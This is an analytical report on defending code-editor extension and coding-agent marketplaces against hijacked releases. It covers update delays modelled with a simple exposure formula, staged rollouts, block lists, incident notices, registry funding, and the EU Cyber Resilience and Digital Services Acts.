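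The delay covers automatic updates but not first installations. Someone who installed Nx Console at 12:40 on May 18 would have received the malicious version even with the delay. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a request on Cursor's forum, jsimecek mentions an open request for Microsoft to cover installations too.

Cursor's equivalent, the install cooldown, covers both. An administrator can set its length in hours, overriding developers' own settings. But the default is zero, so the cooldown doesn't protect a developer who changes nothing. The setting is also easy to miss, since jsimecek learned of it only from a reply to the request. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends the cooldown to companies as a defence against short-lived malicious uploads, which is an equally good reason to turn it on for everyone.

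In the June 2026 forum thread *extensions.autoUpdate setting not available via MDM*, a user found that the policy that stopped automatic extension updates in VS Code did not work in Cursor. The suggested workaround was a settings file that developers could edit, so companies could not rely on it.

Package managers, the tools that install software libraries, have similar delay settings. Bun, npm, pnpm and Yarn each added one within about a year, and Ruby's Bundler added an optional one days before VS Code added its delay. Version 26.1 of Python's pip lets teams block packages less than seven days old. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* cites research in which a seven-day delay would have stopped eight of the ten attacks studied.

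VS Code's delay does not cover code that an extension downloads for itself, such as ReSharper's backend. Agent plugins update through their own marketplaces. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to turn on automatic updates for chosen plugin marketplaces in VS Code and other Copilot tools. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) mentions no waiting period. Plugins need a waiting period as much as extensions do, because a new version can change both an agent's instructions and its tools.

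### How far a bad release gets

A simple model shows how long a delay needs to be. If each editor checks for updates at random moments, on average r times an hour, the probability that it makes no check in t hours is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

If a bad version stays live for T hours and editors wait d hours, only checks during the last T − d hours install it. The share of users reached is therefore about

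1 − exp(−r × max(0, T − d))

The term max(0, T − d) is zero if the marketplace removes the version before the delay ends.

The table assumes that editors check every 12 hours on average, so r is 1/12 per hour. For the August 2025 attack on Nx's npm packages, T is 4 hours. With a two-hour delay, r × (T − d) is 2/12, or about 0.17, and 1 − exp(−0.17) is about 15%.

| Attack | Time live | No delay | Two-hour delay | One-day delay |
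|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace | 18 minutes | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Nx Console on Open VSX | 36 minutes | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Nx packages on npm | 4 hours | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Altered Claude Code extension in Cursor | 11 hours | 60% | 53% | 0%, if the delay applies |
| Cyberhaven's Chrome extension | 30 hours | 92% | 90% | 39% |

The 11 minutes that some reports, including Voss's, give for Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace is the time between the warning email and the withdrawal.

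A two-hour delay stops the shortest attacks completely but makes little difference to long ones. The formula may overstate the protection, because it assumes that an editor that finds a version too new leaves it until its next check. If the editor instead installs the version as soon as the two hours are up, everyone who checked early also gets it, and a delay shorter than the attack protects almost nobody.

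The percentages are rough. For Nx Console, 2.5% of 2.2 million installs is about 54,000, roughly nine times the 6,000 activations that Nx recorded. Many of those installs are probably on computers that people no longer use. Update checks also cluster when people start work. For npm, r has a different meaning because users fetch packages when they run a command. The comparison between delays is more reliable than any single figure.

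Reaching a small share of users can be enough for an attacker. If a company has 100 developers who use Nx Console, and each has a 2.5% chance of receiving the bad version in those 18 minutes, the chance that at least one receives it is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%. The attackers needed only one GitHub employee's computer to reach GitHub's internal repositories.

### When the attacker replaces an old version

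An update delay normally starts when a version is published. Suppose Word Count 0.1.1 comes out on Monday and an attacker swaps the file in a mirror on Thursday. A one-day delay would have ended on Tuesday, so anyone who updates from that mirror after the swap gets the altered file at once. People who already have 0.1.1 are unaffected, because the version number hasn't increased and their editors don't update.

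The attacker replaced Cursor's cached copies of two versions of the Claude Code extension, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so at least one was no longer the newest. Rojas quotes Cursor's statement that the people at risk had requested "specific cached versions" that day. A cooldown might have stopped some of these downloads, but only if the genuine version was very recent.

A signature check at installation would stop this kind of attack however old the file is. Marketplaces and mirrors should also forbid changes to published versions. If the hash of version 0.1.1 changes, the editor should reject the file, since an honest publisher can always release 0.1.2.

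### Security fixes arrive later too

A delay holds back good updates as well as bad ones. A two-hour delay matters little for most fixes, because the flaw has usually been in the extension for months. A week is more serious, because once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then use it against users who are still waiting for the update.

The delay also hurts people who already have a malicious version. If Word Count 0.1.1 contains malware and the publisher releases a clean 0.1.2, every editor with a seven-day delay keeps the malware for another week unless something else removes it.

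Some coding agents release new versions almost every day. If an editor delays updates by two days and considers only the newest version, that version is always too new and the agent never updates. The editor should install the newest version that is at least two days old.

Some developers accept these drawbacks. InfoQ quotes one who waits two weeks before updating npm libraries and says the delay "has avoided more problems than it has caused". Another worked in high-security settings where updates waited a week to a month, except for patches for specific vulnerabilities. Both are reader comments on a news story, so they do not show how typical these experiences are. Any delay longer than a few hours needs an exception for urgent patches.

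### Who notices if everyone waits?

Delaying updates might only work if other users install them first. If an attack is detected only after some users have installed it, and every user waits two hours, detection also comes two hours later. In the model, T grows by the delay d, so T − d stays the same and the delay has no benefit.

This seems to be only a small part of the problem, judging by how people found recent attacks. The email that alerted Nx's maintainer came six minutes after the upload and did not depend on any user installing the extension. During the attack, a user posted a report on GitHub of an unexpected installation, but the maintainers did not see it until well after they had withdrawn the extension.

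Aikido's automatic scanner found the fake Moltbot assistant on the day it appeared. Snyk reports that Microsoft's marketplace team removed a fake extension for the Solidity language a few seconds after publication. Neither detection depended on someone being harmed first. In Cursor, a fake Solidity extension led to the theft of $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

Other cases are less encouraging. The destructive prompt in Amazon Q became public ten days after the attacker changed the code, so even a week-long delay on updates might have ended before then. Cursor removed the altered Claude Code extension "immediately upon detection", but has not said who or what detected it after 11 hours.

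Delays therefore work mainly if scanners and publishers act before they end, and two hours is short for that. An InfoQ reader pointed out that scanners find most malicious npm packages, but a person still has to confirm that the threat is real. The Nx maintainer read the email promptly on a Monday. If an attacker published at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a two-hour delay could easily end before anyone on the team woke up.

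In the TanStack attack, a two-hour limit might only have delayed the malicious package. The package was 77 minutes old when it reached the Nx contributor's computer, so the limit would have blocked it. But the same session ran the installer again 51 minutes later, when the package was just over two hours old, and the limit would have let it through if npm still offered it.

A default delay of one day would be better for extensions that run commands. It would have outlasted every attack in the table except Cyberhaven's and possibly the one on Cursor's cache, depending on when the genuine versions came out. However, the table contains only attacks that somebody found, and attackers can adapt by hiding their code and waiting longer than any delay users would accept. According to InfoQ, one attacker bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, added a backdoor, and left it unused for eight months.

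### The exemption for large publishers

VS Code exempts particular companies, such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, from the delay as "trusted publishers", a term unrelated to trusted publishing. InfoQ calls this a strange exception, because the accounts of publishers with huge numbers of users are the most valuable to steal.

There are some reasons for the exemption. These companies have security staff on call and probably have stricter release procedures than a lone author. Some of their extensions may also need to match a particular version of the editor or of an online service, and could break during a two-hour delay. But attackers can compromise large companies too. The Nx Console attack reached GitHub's internal repositories on May 18, and the June 3 release of VS Code exempted GitHub's extensions from the delay. Nothing suggests that the attackers obtained GitHub's publishing credentials,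 but the theft shows how they might one day do so.

The exempt publishers also make some of the most powerful extensions, including coding agents such as Copilot and Codex. Suppose an exempt agent has ten million users and someone catches a hijacked release after 90 minutes. Under the model, the release would reach about 12% of users, or 1.2 million people, while the ordinary two-hour delay would have reduced that to zero. The exemption delivers legitimate updates two hours earlier, but a user who urgently needs one could bypass the delay by clicking Update.

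Microsoft should apply the delay to every agent that runs commands, whoever publishes it. If it wants to reward safe release procedures, it could set a public standard, such as requiring a second person's approval and a publisher signature, and shorten the delay for any publisher that meets the standard. In the meantime, companies that set a longer delay should test whether it applies to the exempt publishers, because Microsoft's description of the policy does not mention those publishers.

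### Alternatives to a fixed delay

#### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the marketplace offers a new version to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. One of InfoQ's readers suggested releasing to 5% of users immediately, another 10% a couple of hours later, and the rest over several days.

In the model, an attack that lasts 11 hours reaches 60% of the first group (3% of all users) and 53% of the second group (5.3% of all users). That is about 8% of users in total, compared with 53% under a two-hour delay for everyone. For an 18-minute attack, the two-hour delay is better because it protects everyone, while the staged rollout still exposes the first group. The marketplace could combine the two by waiting two hours and then releasing the update to 5% of users first.

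Staging also keeps some early users, who can report problems that scanners miss. It is less useful to a large company, because if 100 of its developers use the extension, about five will be in the first group, and an attacker may need only one of them. Companies can run their own stages instead. Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments* recommends this for VS Code itself, with a new build deployed to a test group and checked before it goes to more users.

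The marketplace has to control the percentages. If the publisher sets them, an attacker with the publisher's account will choose 100%.

#### A fast path for security fixes

A fast path lets an urgent fix skip the delay. A fix could qualify by passing the quick review suggested earlier for fixes that only change existing code, provided that a second person at the publisher has also approved the release.

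Once the marketplace has identified a version as malicious, editors that have it should install a checked clean release without waiting.

#### Renewed consent

Chrome's rule that a new permission needs the user's consent would also limit what a hijacked update to a small extension could do, if editors enforced permissions. If an update to Word Count asked for permission to contact a server, most users would have good reason to refuse.

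The rule would help less with a general coding agent, because an attacker who took over the agent could steal a lot without requesting new permissions.

#### Pinned versions

A company can also stay on specific versions it has tested. Microsoft's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* explains how an administrator can list the permitted versions of each extension. VS Code then disables any other version. Microsoft also offers a private marketplace, where a company can keep its own copies of public extensions.

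Pinning gives the strongest protection against a hijacked update, because a new version cannot run until somebody approves it. It also takes the most work, because the list does not accept version ranges and an administrator must add each version by hand. An agent with daily releases would need constant attention. If nobody maintains the list, developers will keep running versions with old flaws.

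If the list contains a syntax error, VS Code silently ignores all of it, much as the old version of pnpm ignored its seven-day limit. Microsoft advises administrators to check the policy on a test machine first. An editor should instead show an error and keep using the last valid list.

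## Detecting, removing and reporting a bad extension

An update delay helps only if somebody finds and removes the bad version before the delay ends. If an attacker publishes a harmful version of Word Count, the publisher, a scanner or a user has to detect it, and the marketplace has to stop offering the file. Code editors then have to disable or uninstall the copies people already have, and mirrors have to delete theirs. Finally, somebody has to tell the victims, because the malware may already have stolen their passwords.

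The table shows how the three marketplaces that serve VS Code extensions handle most of these steps.

| Step | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX | Cursor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the publisher to each upload | Automatic email | No email as of May 2026 | Does not apply, because publishers upload to Open VSX |
| Stop new downloads | Staff or the publisher withdraw the version | Staff or the publisher withdraw the version | Staff remove it from the cache |
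| Remove installed copies | VS Code automatically uninstalls extensions on Microsoft's block list | Publishes a list of malicious extensions, which each editor has to act on | In October 2026, users ran a clean-up script themselves |
| Tell people | A public list of removed extensions | Public advisories after some incidents | In-app notices and emails after the October attack |

Chrome and Firefox can also switch off an installed extension remotely.

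### The email that exposed the Nx Console attack

Microsoft's marketplace emails the publisher after every upload, which is how Nx learned of the malicious release. Hsu admits that the team could have missed such a routine message.

Open VSX sent no email, and the maintainer didn't think to check it until after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace. The malicious version stayed on Open VSX for about 36 minutes. Withdrawing both copies at the same time would have cut that to 14 minutes.

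Every marketplace should send an email when a new version is released, since emails cost almost nothing. The email should go to everyone on the publisher's team, because an attacker who controls one person's account may be able to delete the message from that inbox. It should name the account that made the release and include a link that withdraws the version immediately. An attacker could use the link to withdraw a good version, but the publisher could quickly restore it.

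Release emails protect coding agents with daily releases less well, because their maintainers would soon stop reading them. The marketplace could send a more prominent alert when a release looks unusual. In 2025 the Open VSX team looked for unusual releases when it checked whether anyone had misused its publishing system. According to the Eclipse Foundation's security advisory, the signs included versions with no matching release in the source repository, differences from Microsoft's marketplace and a sudden change in who was publishing. The team flagged 61 versions of extensions on the registry's automatic publishing list, and none showed evidence of compromise. Such signs are therefore reliable enough to trigger a more prominent email but not automatic blocking.

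### How many people had the bad version?

Counts for the malicious Nx Console version ranged from 28 installs, reported by Microsoft, to about 6,000 activations, recorded in the usage data that the extension sends to Nx. Nx could not reconcile the figures, so it advised everyone who had automatic updates turned on during the 39-minute attack to treat their computer as compromised. Because the extension had about 2.2 million installs, that could mean a very large number of people replacing their credentials, most of whom never received the malicious version.

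Neither figure measures how many computers ran the bad version, which is the number that matters. Nx says it collects a client ID and the extension's version, so it could probably count distinct clients, but Hsu reports only total activations.

Telemetry also misses people who have turned it off. VisualText's *VSCode Activity Stats*, a usage page for another VS Code extension, describes its totals as lower bounds for this reason. It also counts machines rather than people, so a developer with a laptop and a desktop appears twice. If c computers report the bad version and a share s of all computers send no telemetry, the true number of affected computers is about c / (1 − s). With 1,500 reporting computers and a quarter of all computers sending no telemetry, the estimate is 1,500 / 0.75 = 2,000. Nobody has published a reliable value of s for Nx Console's users, and security-minded companies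 may be more likely than others to turn telemetry off.

The number of downloads can be lower or higher than the number of users who received a bad extension. Open VSX's 41 downloads came from 21 internet addresses, but one address can belong to a whole office or to a mirror that downloads a package once and passes it on to many users. Bots can inflate the count, as they did in the GlassWorm campaign.

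The best source for counting the computers that downloaded a bad version is probably the log of the server that delivered the file, because it covers updates and does not depend on telemetry. Cursor seems to have used a similar source for its upper limit of 5,000 users, which refers to those who requested particular cached versions of the Claude Code extension on October 29. After an attack, a marketplace should publish its count of distinct computers, and every mirror should add its own figure.

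### Removing copies that people already have

When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the listing and may ban the publisher. It also adds the extension to its block list, which makes VS Code uninstall existing copies and refuse new ones. Microsoft also uses the list when an extension depends on a library with a security flaw.

The idea of a block list dates back to at least 2018, when malicious code turned up in event-stream, an npm library that some VS Code extensions used. Visual Studio Code's *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (2018) explains that the team scanned every extension in the marketplace, automatically uninstalled the affected ones and published their names. The team described the removal as temporary and as a way to protect the extensions' authors as well as their users.

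When a publisher withdraws a version, new downloads stop but installed copies remain. Nx withdrew a malicious version of its Nx Console extension, and its postmortem gives users a command to check whether they still have it. Publishers should be able to mark a withdrawn version as malicious so that code editors uninstall it. This should apply only to that version, since most Nx Console users had a safe one.

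#### Why uninstalling was not enough

The altered Claude Code extension put files outside its own folder. On a Mac, it set up a program that macOS starts at login. On Windows, it tried to create a scheduled task and, if that failed, added a script to the Startup folder. These scripts tried to connect to the attacker's server about every 60 seconds and kept running after the user uninstalled the extension.

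Automatic uninstallation can make things worse if the editor does it silently. It removes the extension's folder, which is the most obvious sign that a computer had the malware, and a developer who never sees the folder may not think to replace stolen credentials. The editor should record which version it removed and when, and show a warning that stays until the user dismisses it.

A hijacked coding agent might also have changed a project's rule files, added code to a repository or created new access keys in a cloud account. No editor can undo all of that, so the warning has to list the places the user should check.

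### What a useful notice contains

Cursor's notice of October 29 is a good model in most respects. It gave the affected version, the hours of the attack with the time zone, and a plain account of what the malware did and which parts usually failed. It included a one-line command that checked for the attacker's login key, as well as scripts that removed the malware and reported an error if anything remained. It advised users to replace their credentials using a different, trusted computer, and to consider whether to rebuild the affected one. For security teams, it listed file hashes, server addresses and file locations.

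The notice also had weaknesses. Its check command printed "machine not impacted" if it did not find the attacker's key, but the malware also sent details of the computer to the attacker. An affected machine would wrongly get a clean result if the key was missing, perhaps because someone had already deleted it. "Key not found" would have been a safer message.

Cursor's correction was also hard to follow because it didn't state exactly what changed, as corrections should. The Japanese edition ends with a dated line saying that Cursor had updated the technical indicators and clarified the affected versions. The line doesn't mention that the Windows hash first listed for version 2.1.313 belonged to 2.1.312, or that the original Mac hash was no longer on the list.

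A notice also has to reach the people who need it. Nx published its advisory about four and a half hours after the first warning, announced it on X and Discord, and contacted affected users directly. Many developers who use an extension don't follow its publisher on social media. Cursor used in-app notices and email, and sent team administrators a list of the keys to replace if the attacker had obtained any.

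Editors could warn affected users without the marketplace having to track or identify them. Each editor would download the list of bad versions, compare it with its own record of installed extensions, and warn the user if there was a match. Malware on the computer might suppress the warning, so marketplaces should also email users whose addresses they have.

### Who controls the block list?

Remote blocking lets a company disable software on other people's computers, and the company can make mistakes. In February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme – Free, a colour theme with 3.9 million installs, after researchers reported malicious code in it and Microsoft's own security researchers agreed. VS Code uninstalled the theme automatically, and Microsoft banned its publisher, whose extensions had about 13.2 million installs in total, according to SC Media. The developer objected, and the following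 month Microsoft concluded that the theme was not malicious, restored the extensions and apologised.

The power to remove extensions could also be deliberately misused. Microsoft sells a coding agent, and its marketplace lists competing agents. A government could press a marketplace to remove a tool it disliked.

These are good reasons to limit remote blocking but not to abandon it. VS Code normally updates itself, so Microsoft can already change what the editor does on most users' computers. The block list adds little to that power, and abusing it would be a large risk for Microsoft because users can see when an extension is removed. Blocking a harmless extension by mistake also usually does much less harm than blocking a malicious one too late. People who lost Material Theme had to use different colours for a few weeks, though its developer suffered a more serious loss. The malicious Nx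 Console release could steal every credential on a victim's machine.

A few limits would make mistakes easier to correct:

- The marketplace may block an extension remotely only for malware or a serious security flaw, and not for breaking other rules.
- The editor disables the extension and keeps its files, so that the user can restore it and investigators can examine it.
- The marketplace publishes the reason on the same day and gives the developer an answer to an appeal within a fixed time.
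- Users can turn an extension back on from a separate developer mode, although a company may forbid this on its own computers.

The marketplace should also sign the block list, because an attacker who could edit it might use it to switch off security tools.

### Copies in other marketplaces

Removing an extension from one marketplace does not remove it from others. Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* warns companies to check their own mirrors and Open VSX, because malicious entries sometimes remain there after Microsoft removes them. Attackers also publish in several places at once, as they did with the two colour themes that Boychenko reported in October.

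A malware campaign can return even to a marketplace that has already removed it. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) reported in November that GlassWorm had returned to Open VSX a month after its discovery, in three extensions with over 10,000 downloads.

The Eclipse Foundation said in 2025 that it was working with other marketplace operators, including VS Code's, to share intelligence. A shared, machine-readable removal list would be faster. Each entry would need the extension's identifier, version, file hash and publisher account, and the date and reason for its removal.

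Every marketplace could automatically block a file whose hash was on a shared list of bad extensions. A match on the name alone should only prompt a check by staff, because different publishers can use the same name on different marketplaces. Sharing would also spread errors. If the list had existed in February 2025, Microsoft's mistake about Material Theme could have removed the extension from every marketplace within minutes. Each marketplace should therefore handle appeals on its own.

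### Names that become free again

Removing an extension can let someone else reuse its name. ReversingLabs found a malicious extension called "shiba" on Microsoft's marketplace that reused the name of an extension removed earlier, although Microsoft's documentation stated that every name was unique. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Exploit Name Reuse Loophole*, this was possible because publishers could remove an extension completely instead of unpublishing it, and complete removal made the name available to others.

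Extension packs make this more dangerous because they install a whole set of extensions by name. The Next Web's *Bloom Security's Extension Resurrection research exposes a blind spot in developer security* describes packs that listed extensions that did not exist on the marketplace. An attacker could publish malware under one of those names, and the pack would install it automatically. The problem affected 677 of 4,179 packs for VS Code (16%) and 94 of 321 on Open VSX (29%). Both marketplaces have since added protections.

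The simplest rule is never to give a deleted name to a different account, but it needs an exception for impersonated publishers, such as the three that Open VSX allowed to claim their names in August. Gooding points out that a security team with an older copy of Open VSX's list of malicious extensions might block the genuine ones, while a team with the new list might not recognise the old malware. Teams should therefore track exact versions and file hashes as well as names. Open VSX keeps the history of its list in a public repository, but it had not published a general policy for returning names.

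### Public records and outside researchers

Microsoft publishes a list of the extensions it has removed. The Hacker News (2025) used it in December 2025 to find a third malicious extension from the publisher BigBlack, after researchers had named two. Microsoft had removed those two on December 5 and December 8. Checking a publisher's other extensions as soon as one proves malicious could prevent that kind of delay.

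Marketplaces should disclose when each malicious extension was published, detected, reported and removed, along with the number of computers affected, so that outsiders can tell slow detection from slow removal. Checkmarx gives these four dates for each malicious extension. One appeared in May 2024 and was available for 16 months before Checkmarx detected and reported it on September 25, 2025. Microsoft removed it the next day. Only 15 people had installed it, which may be why nobody noticed it sooner.

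Open VSX's July 2025 advisory on its publishing flaw is a good example of public reporting. It gives the dates of the report, the fix and the disclosure, explains how the team searched for misuse, and gives the number of extensions examined. Open VSX received the report on May 4 and finished the fix on June 24, which is a long time for a flaw that could have let an attacker publish under any name. The foundation deserves credit for disclosing it.

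Koi's researchers had found that flaw. In April 2026 the Eclipse Foundation started a programme to encourage such reports (Loungou, 2026, *The Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Security Researcher Recognition Program*). The programme does not pay money, but researchers who report a problem responsibly can receive a place in a public hall of fame, digital badges, certificates and merchandise, depending on the finding's impact and the quality of the report.

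Unpaid reporting probably suits security companies, which gain publicity from their discoveries. An independent researcher who needs the income may prefer to work on products whose makers pay for reported flaws. Even a small payment for the first report of each malicious extension might attract more people, though it could also encourage some to upload malware and then report it. A marketplace could reduce that risk by paying only for reports of extensions that had been public for some time and came from an account unrelated to the reporter.

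## Who makes the rules, who pays and what the law requires

Rewarding researchers, hiring reviewers for coding agents and answering appeals quickly all cost money. Much of that money would have to come from companies that sell coding agents, some of which also write the rules their competitors have to follow.

### Marketplaces whose owners sell agents

Microsoft runs the Visual Studio Marketplace and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. Google runs the Chrome Web Store and sells Antigravity. Cursor's editor has its own agent, but its marketplace also carries Claude Code, a competitor. Any of these companies could gain by reviewing a competitor's release slowly or ranking its own agent first in search results. There seems to be no public case of one doing this on purpose, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a slow review was unfair.

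Microsoft's terms of use, last updated in January 2025, also allow people to use the marketplace's extensions only with Microsoft products, such as VS Code, Visual Studio and GitHub Codespaces (Microsoft, 2025). Some extensions, including Microsoft's *C# Dev Kit for Visual Studio Code and its family of extensions*, repeat this limit in their own licences, so it still applies to copies obtained elsewhere. Microsoft says that it publishes its extensions as open source when it can, but that some rely on proprietary code or licensed tools, and that its teams have different business models.

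In the Cursor forum thread *Compliance*, a user asked how Cursor could offer Microsoft's C# and C/C++ extensions under these terms, since they were not on Open VSX either. When well-known extensions are missing from Open VSX, counterfeiters can publish fakes there under the familiar names.

Microsoft has a reasonable case for its limits. It pays for the servers and the security staff, and it has no obvious duty to do so for competing editors. Its protections also depend on VS Code checking signatures and uninstalling blocked extensions, and Microsoft cannot make another editor do either. But Microsoft could still give Open VSX a list of verified publishers and their extension names, which would help stop counterfeits without letting any other editor use the marketplace.

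The terms also let Microsoft remove content without notice "for any reason whatsoever". A user who wins a claim against Microsoft can recover at most $5, except where local law forbids such limits.

### Who pays for Open VSX

Open VSX served over 250 million downloads a month by November 2025, five times the 2023 level, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open, extensible and AI-ready*. Monthly downloads have since more than doubled, according to the foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX graduates to mature phase*.

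Requests have grown even faster. Peak daily traffic was over 50 million requests according to Loungou's announcement of March 3, 2026, and over 200 million according to the Eclipse Foundation's announcement seven weeks later. At 300 million downloads a month, or about 10 million a day, that is up to 20 requests per download. Most requests that aren't downloads are probably searches and checks for new versions. The foundation says one developer using agents can now create as much load as dozens of traditional users.

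Several companies that depend on the registry now help pay for it. AWS has funded work on traffic management, malware detection and reliability, and Cursor also contributes. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supported the checks that Open VSX now runs before publication. Google (2026) sponsors Open VSX and joined the Eclipse Foundation in April as a strategic member, which gives it a board seat.

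The foundation began selling a managed service on April 21, 2026, with AWS, Google and Cursor as its first customers. The service promises 99.95% availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and customers receive credits if availability falls below that level. Companies pay according to how many requests per second they make, while individual developers and open-source projects use the registry for free.

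All three customers sell editors with coding agents. They compete with one another, which makes it harder for any one of them to bend the rules in its favor, and the foundation keeps control of the registry. Still, the foundation should publish its reasons whenever it removes a customer's extension or a competitor's.

The foundation's announced guarantees cover uptime, capacity and support, but set no time limit for removing a malicious extension. Paying customers could ask for one, with credits if the foundation misses it.

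Other registries have similar money problems. In September 2025 their operators, including the Eclipse Foundation, published an open letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). In May 2026 several of them formed a working group on funding, which the Rust Foundation (2026) joined as a founding member.

The governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, agreed in *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) that registries' current funding model is unsustainable. Most registries rely on donated computing credits and small teams, often of two or three people. From January to mid-September 2026, 1.8 million malicious packages across the registries needed human analysis and removal. At one minute each, that would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 people working for a year.

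The board's members said they intended to pay as customers. The signatories include GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Woollacott, 2026, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*). The statement lists Open VSX among the registries they depend on, so Microsoft has publicly backed funding for the main alternative to its own marketplace. But this is only an intention to pay, so the registries can't hire reviewers with it yet.

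### Which extensions the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most others begin on December 11, 2027. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the law. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

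The law covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the guidance names browser extensions as an example, and the same reasoning should cover code editor extensions. The law normally doesn't cover a coding agent that runs entirely on a company's servers and that people use through a web browser.

Many agents run partly on a remote server, where a model handles the extension's requests. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and the product would lose a function without it. The model service probably counts when Anthropic supplies both the extension and the model, but probably not when an agent such as Cline connects to a provider the user has chosen.

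The law also applies only to products supplied commercially. The table applies the guidance to some typical extensions, using the summary in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

| Extension | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Word Count, free and open source, by one person | Outside the law, even with a donation link |
| An agent that users pay for | Covered, with the publisher as its manufacturer |
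| A free, open-source agent that earns money through the publisher's paid model service | Probably covered in the same way |
| A free extension that requires personal data for advertising | Covered in the same way |
| The free edition of a company's paid open-source extension | Lighter duties for the company, as an "open-source software steward" |

Most hobbyists would therefore have none of the new duties, while the publishers of the most popular agents would have all of them. From December 2027 those publishers will have to assess their products' risks and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. An update that changes data flows in an unforeseen way may count as a new product and need a new assessment. Publishers that update their agents daily will have to check for this whenever an update connects the agent to a new server.

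A steward is an organisation that supports open-source software without selling it. *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (Springlex, 2024) requires stewards to have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and the voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities. The law exempts stewards from fines, but manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Eclipse Foundation is probably a steward of the software that runs Open VSX. That wouldn't make it responsible for the extensions there, because whoever controls the releases of open-source software is responsible for it.

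### Reporting an attack

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go through a shared online platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. An incident counts as severe if it leads to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The hijacked Nx Console release fits this description well.

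The duty also covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. The deadline runs from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of what has happened. The new platform has no field yet for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) advises companies to prove this from their own records. A company could be tempted to claim it became aware later than it did.

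#### Who should have reported the attack on Cursor?

The altered Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's cache seven weeks after the reporting duties began. Neither Anthropic nor Open VSX had released the altered file. Cursor sells the editor and ran the cache, so it is the most likely of the three to have had a duty to report.

The guidance leaves some doubt about whether the duty applied even to Cursor. It treats the systems that distribute a manufacturer's security updates as internal rather than part of the product. An extension cache resembles such a system, but users also search for and install extensions through it, which is one of the editor's functions. The stronger reading is that the duty applied, because Cursor's editor delivered malicious code to its users.

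The law is less clear about marketplaces. Under one of its recitals, a host becomes a distributor if it supplies software commercially, but not if it merely hosts the software on an open repository. A distributor has to check, for example, that a product carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules. Open VSX is free for most users but now charges large companies for access, and neither the law nor the summaries of the guidance settle whether that makes it a distributor.

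An editor's manufacturer has a clearer duty for built-in extensions, because they are components of the editor and the manufacturer must check them with due diligence. *CRA Due Diligence* (Loungou, 2026) discusses this duty from the perspective of open-source projects. An extension that the user later installs from the marketplace is probably a separate product.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs companies that host other people's content. It almost certainly covers extension marketplaces, because they store publishers' packages and offer them to the public.

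The Act does not require marketplaces to scan uploads. It forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor content, and a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. The protection ends if the host learns of the content and fails to act quickly, so a marketplace that ignored a credible malware report for a week would be taking a legal risk. Hosts do not lose the protection by checking uploads voluntarily, so legal risk is a weak reason not to scan.

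The Act protects publishers more than Microsoft's terms do. A host that removes content must normally give the publisher specific reasons. Platforms, except those run by small companies, must also offer an appeal that is not decided by a machine alone. These duties would help a developer in the same position as Material Theme's. It is less clear whether they would help the password-masking extension's developer, because Microsoft's scanner blocked the uploads before publication and most of the Act's examples involve content that is already public.

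Platforms where consumers buy from traders must also collect traders' identity details. This rule may rarely apply to coding agents, because a developer who buys one for work is not a consumer.

### Measures in the United States

The US government's main measure for package registries is voluntary. In February 2024, CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, published security levels with the Open Source Security Foundation and encouraged registries to adopt them. No US rule comparable to the Cyber Resilience Act legally requires marketplaces to review extensions.

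General consumer law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, so it could act against a marketplace that advertised malware checks it did not run. It would be much harder to bring a case against a marketplace that ran its checks honestly and missed some malware.

### Security rules and unfair advantage

Strict rules can unintentionally protect established companies. A large publisher can spread the cost of lawyers, source review and a second approver over millions of users, while a new competitor might have only a few hundred. Exemptions add to this advantage. For example, the exemption from VS Code's update delay lets large publishers get new features to users sooner than smaller competitors can.

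Regulators have faced the same problem with phones. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a few very large companies, known as gatekeepers, to allow other app stores on their operating systems. Gatekeepers may still protect a device's integrity, but only through strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which they must justify. Apple therefore lets other stores distribute iPhone apps in the EU but still checks each app for malware and other basic problems.

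The Commission was less accepting of Apple's limits on payment. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, finding that Apple had not shown the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. In 2021, the American judge in *Epic v. Apple* had similarly left app review in place but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay.

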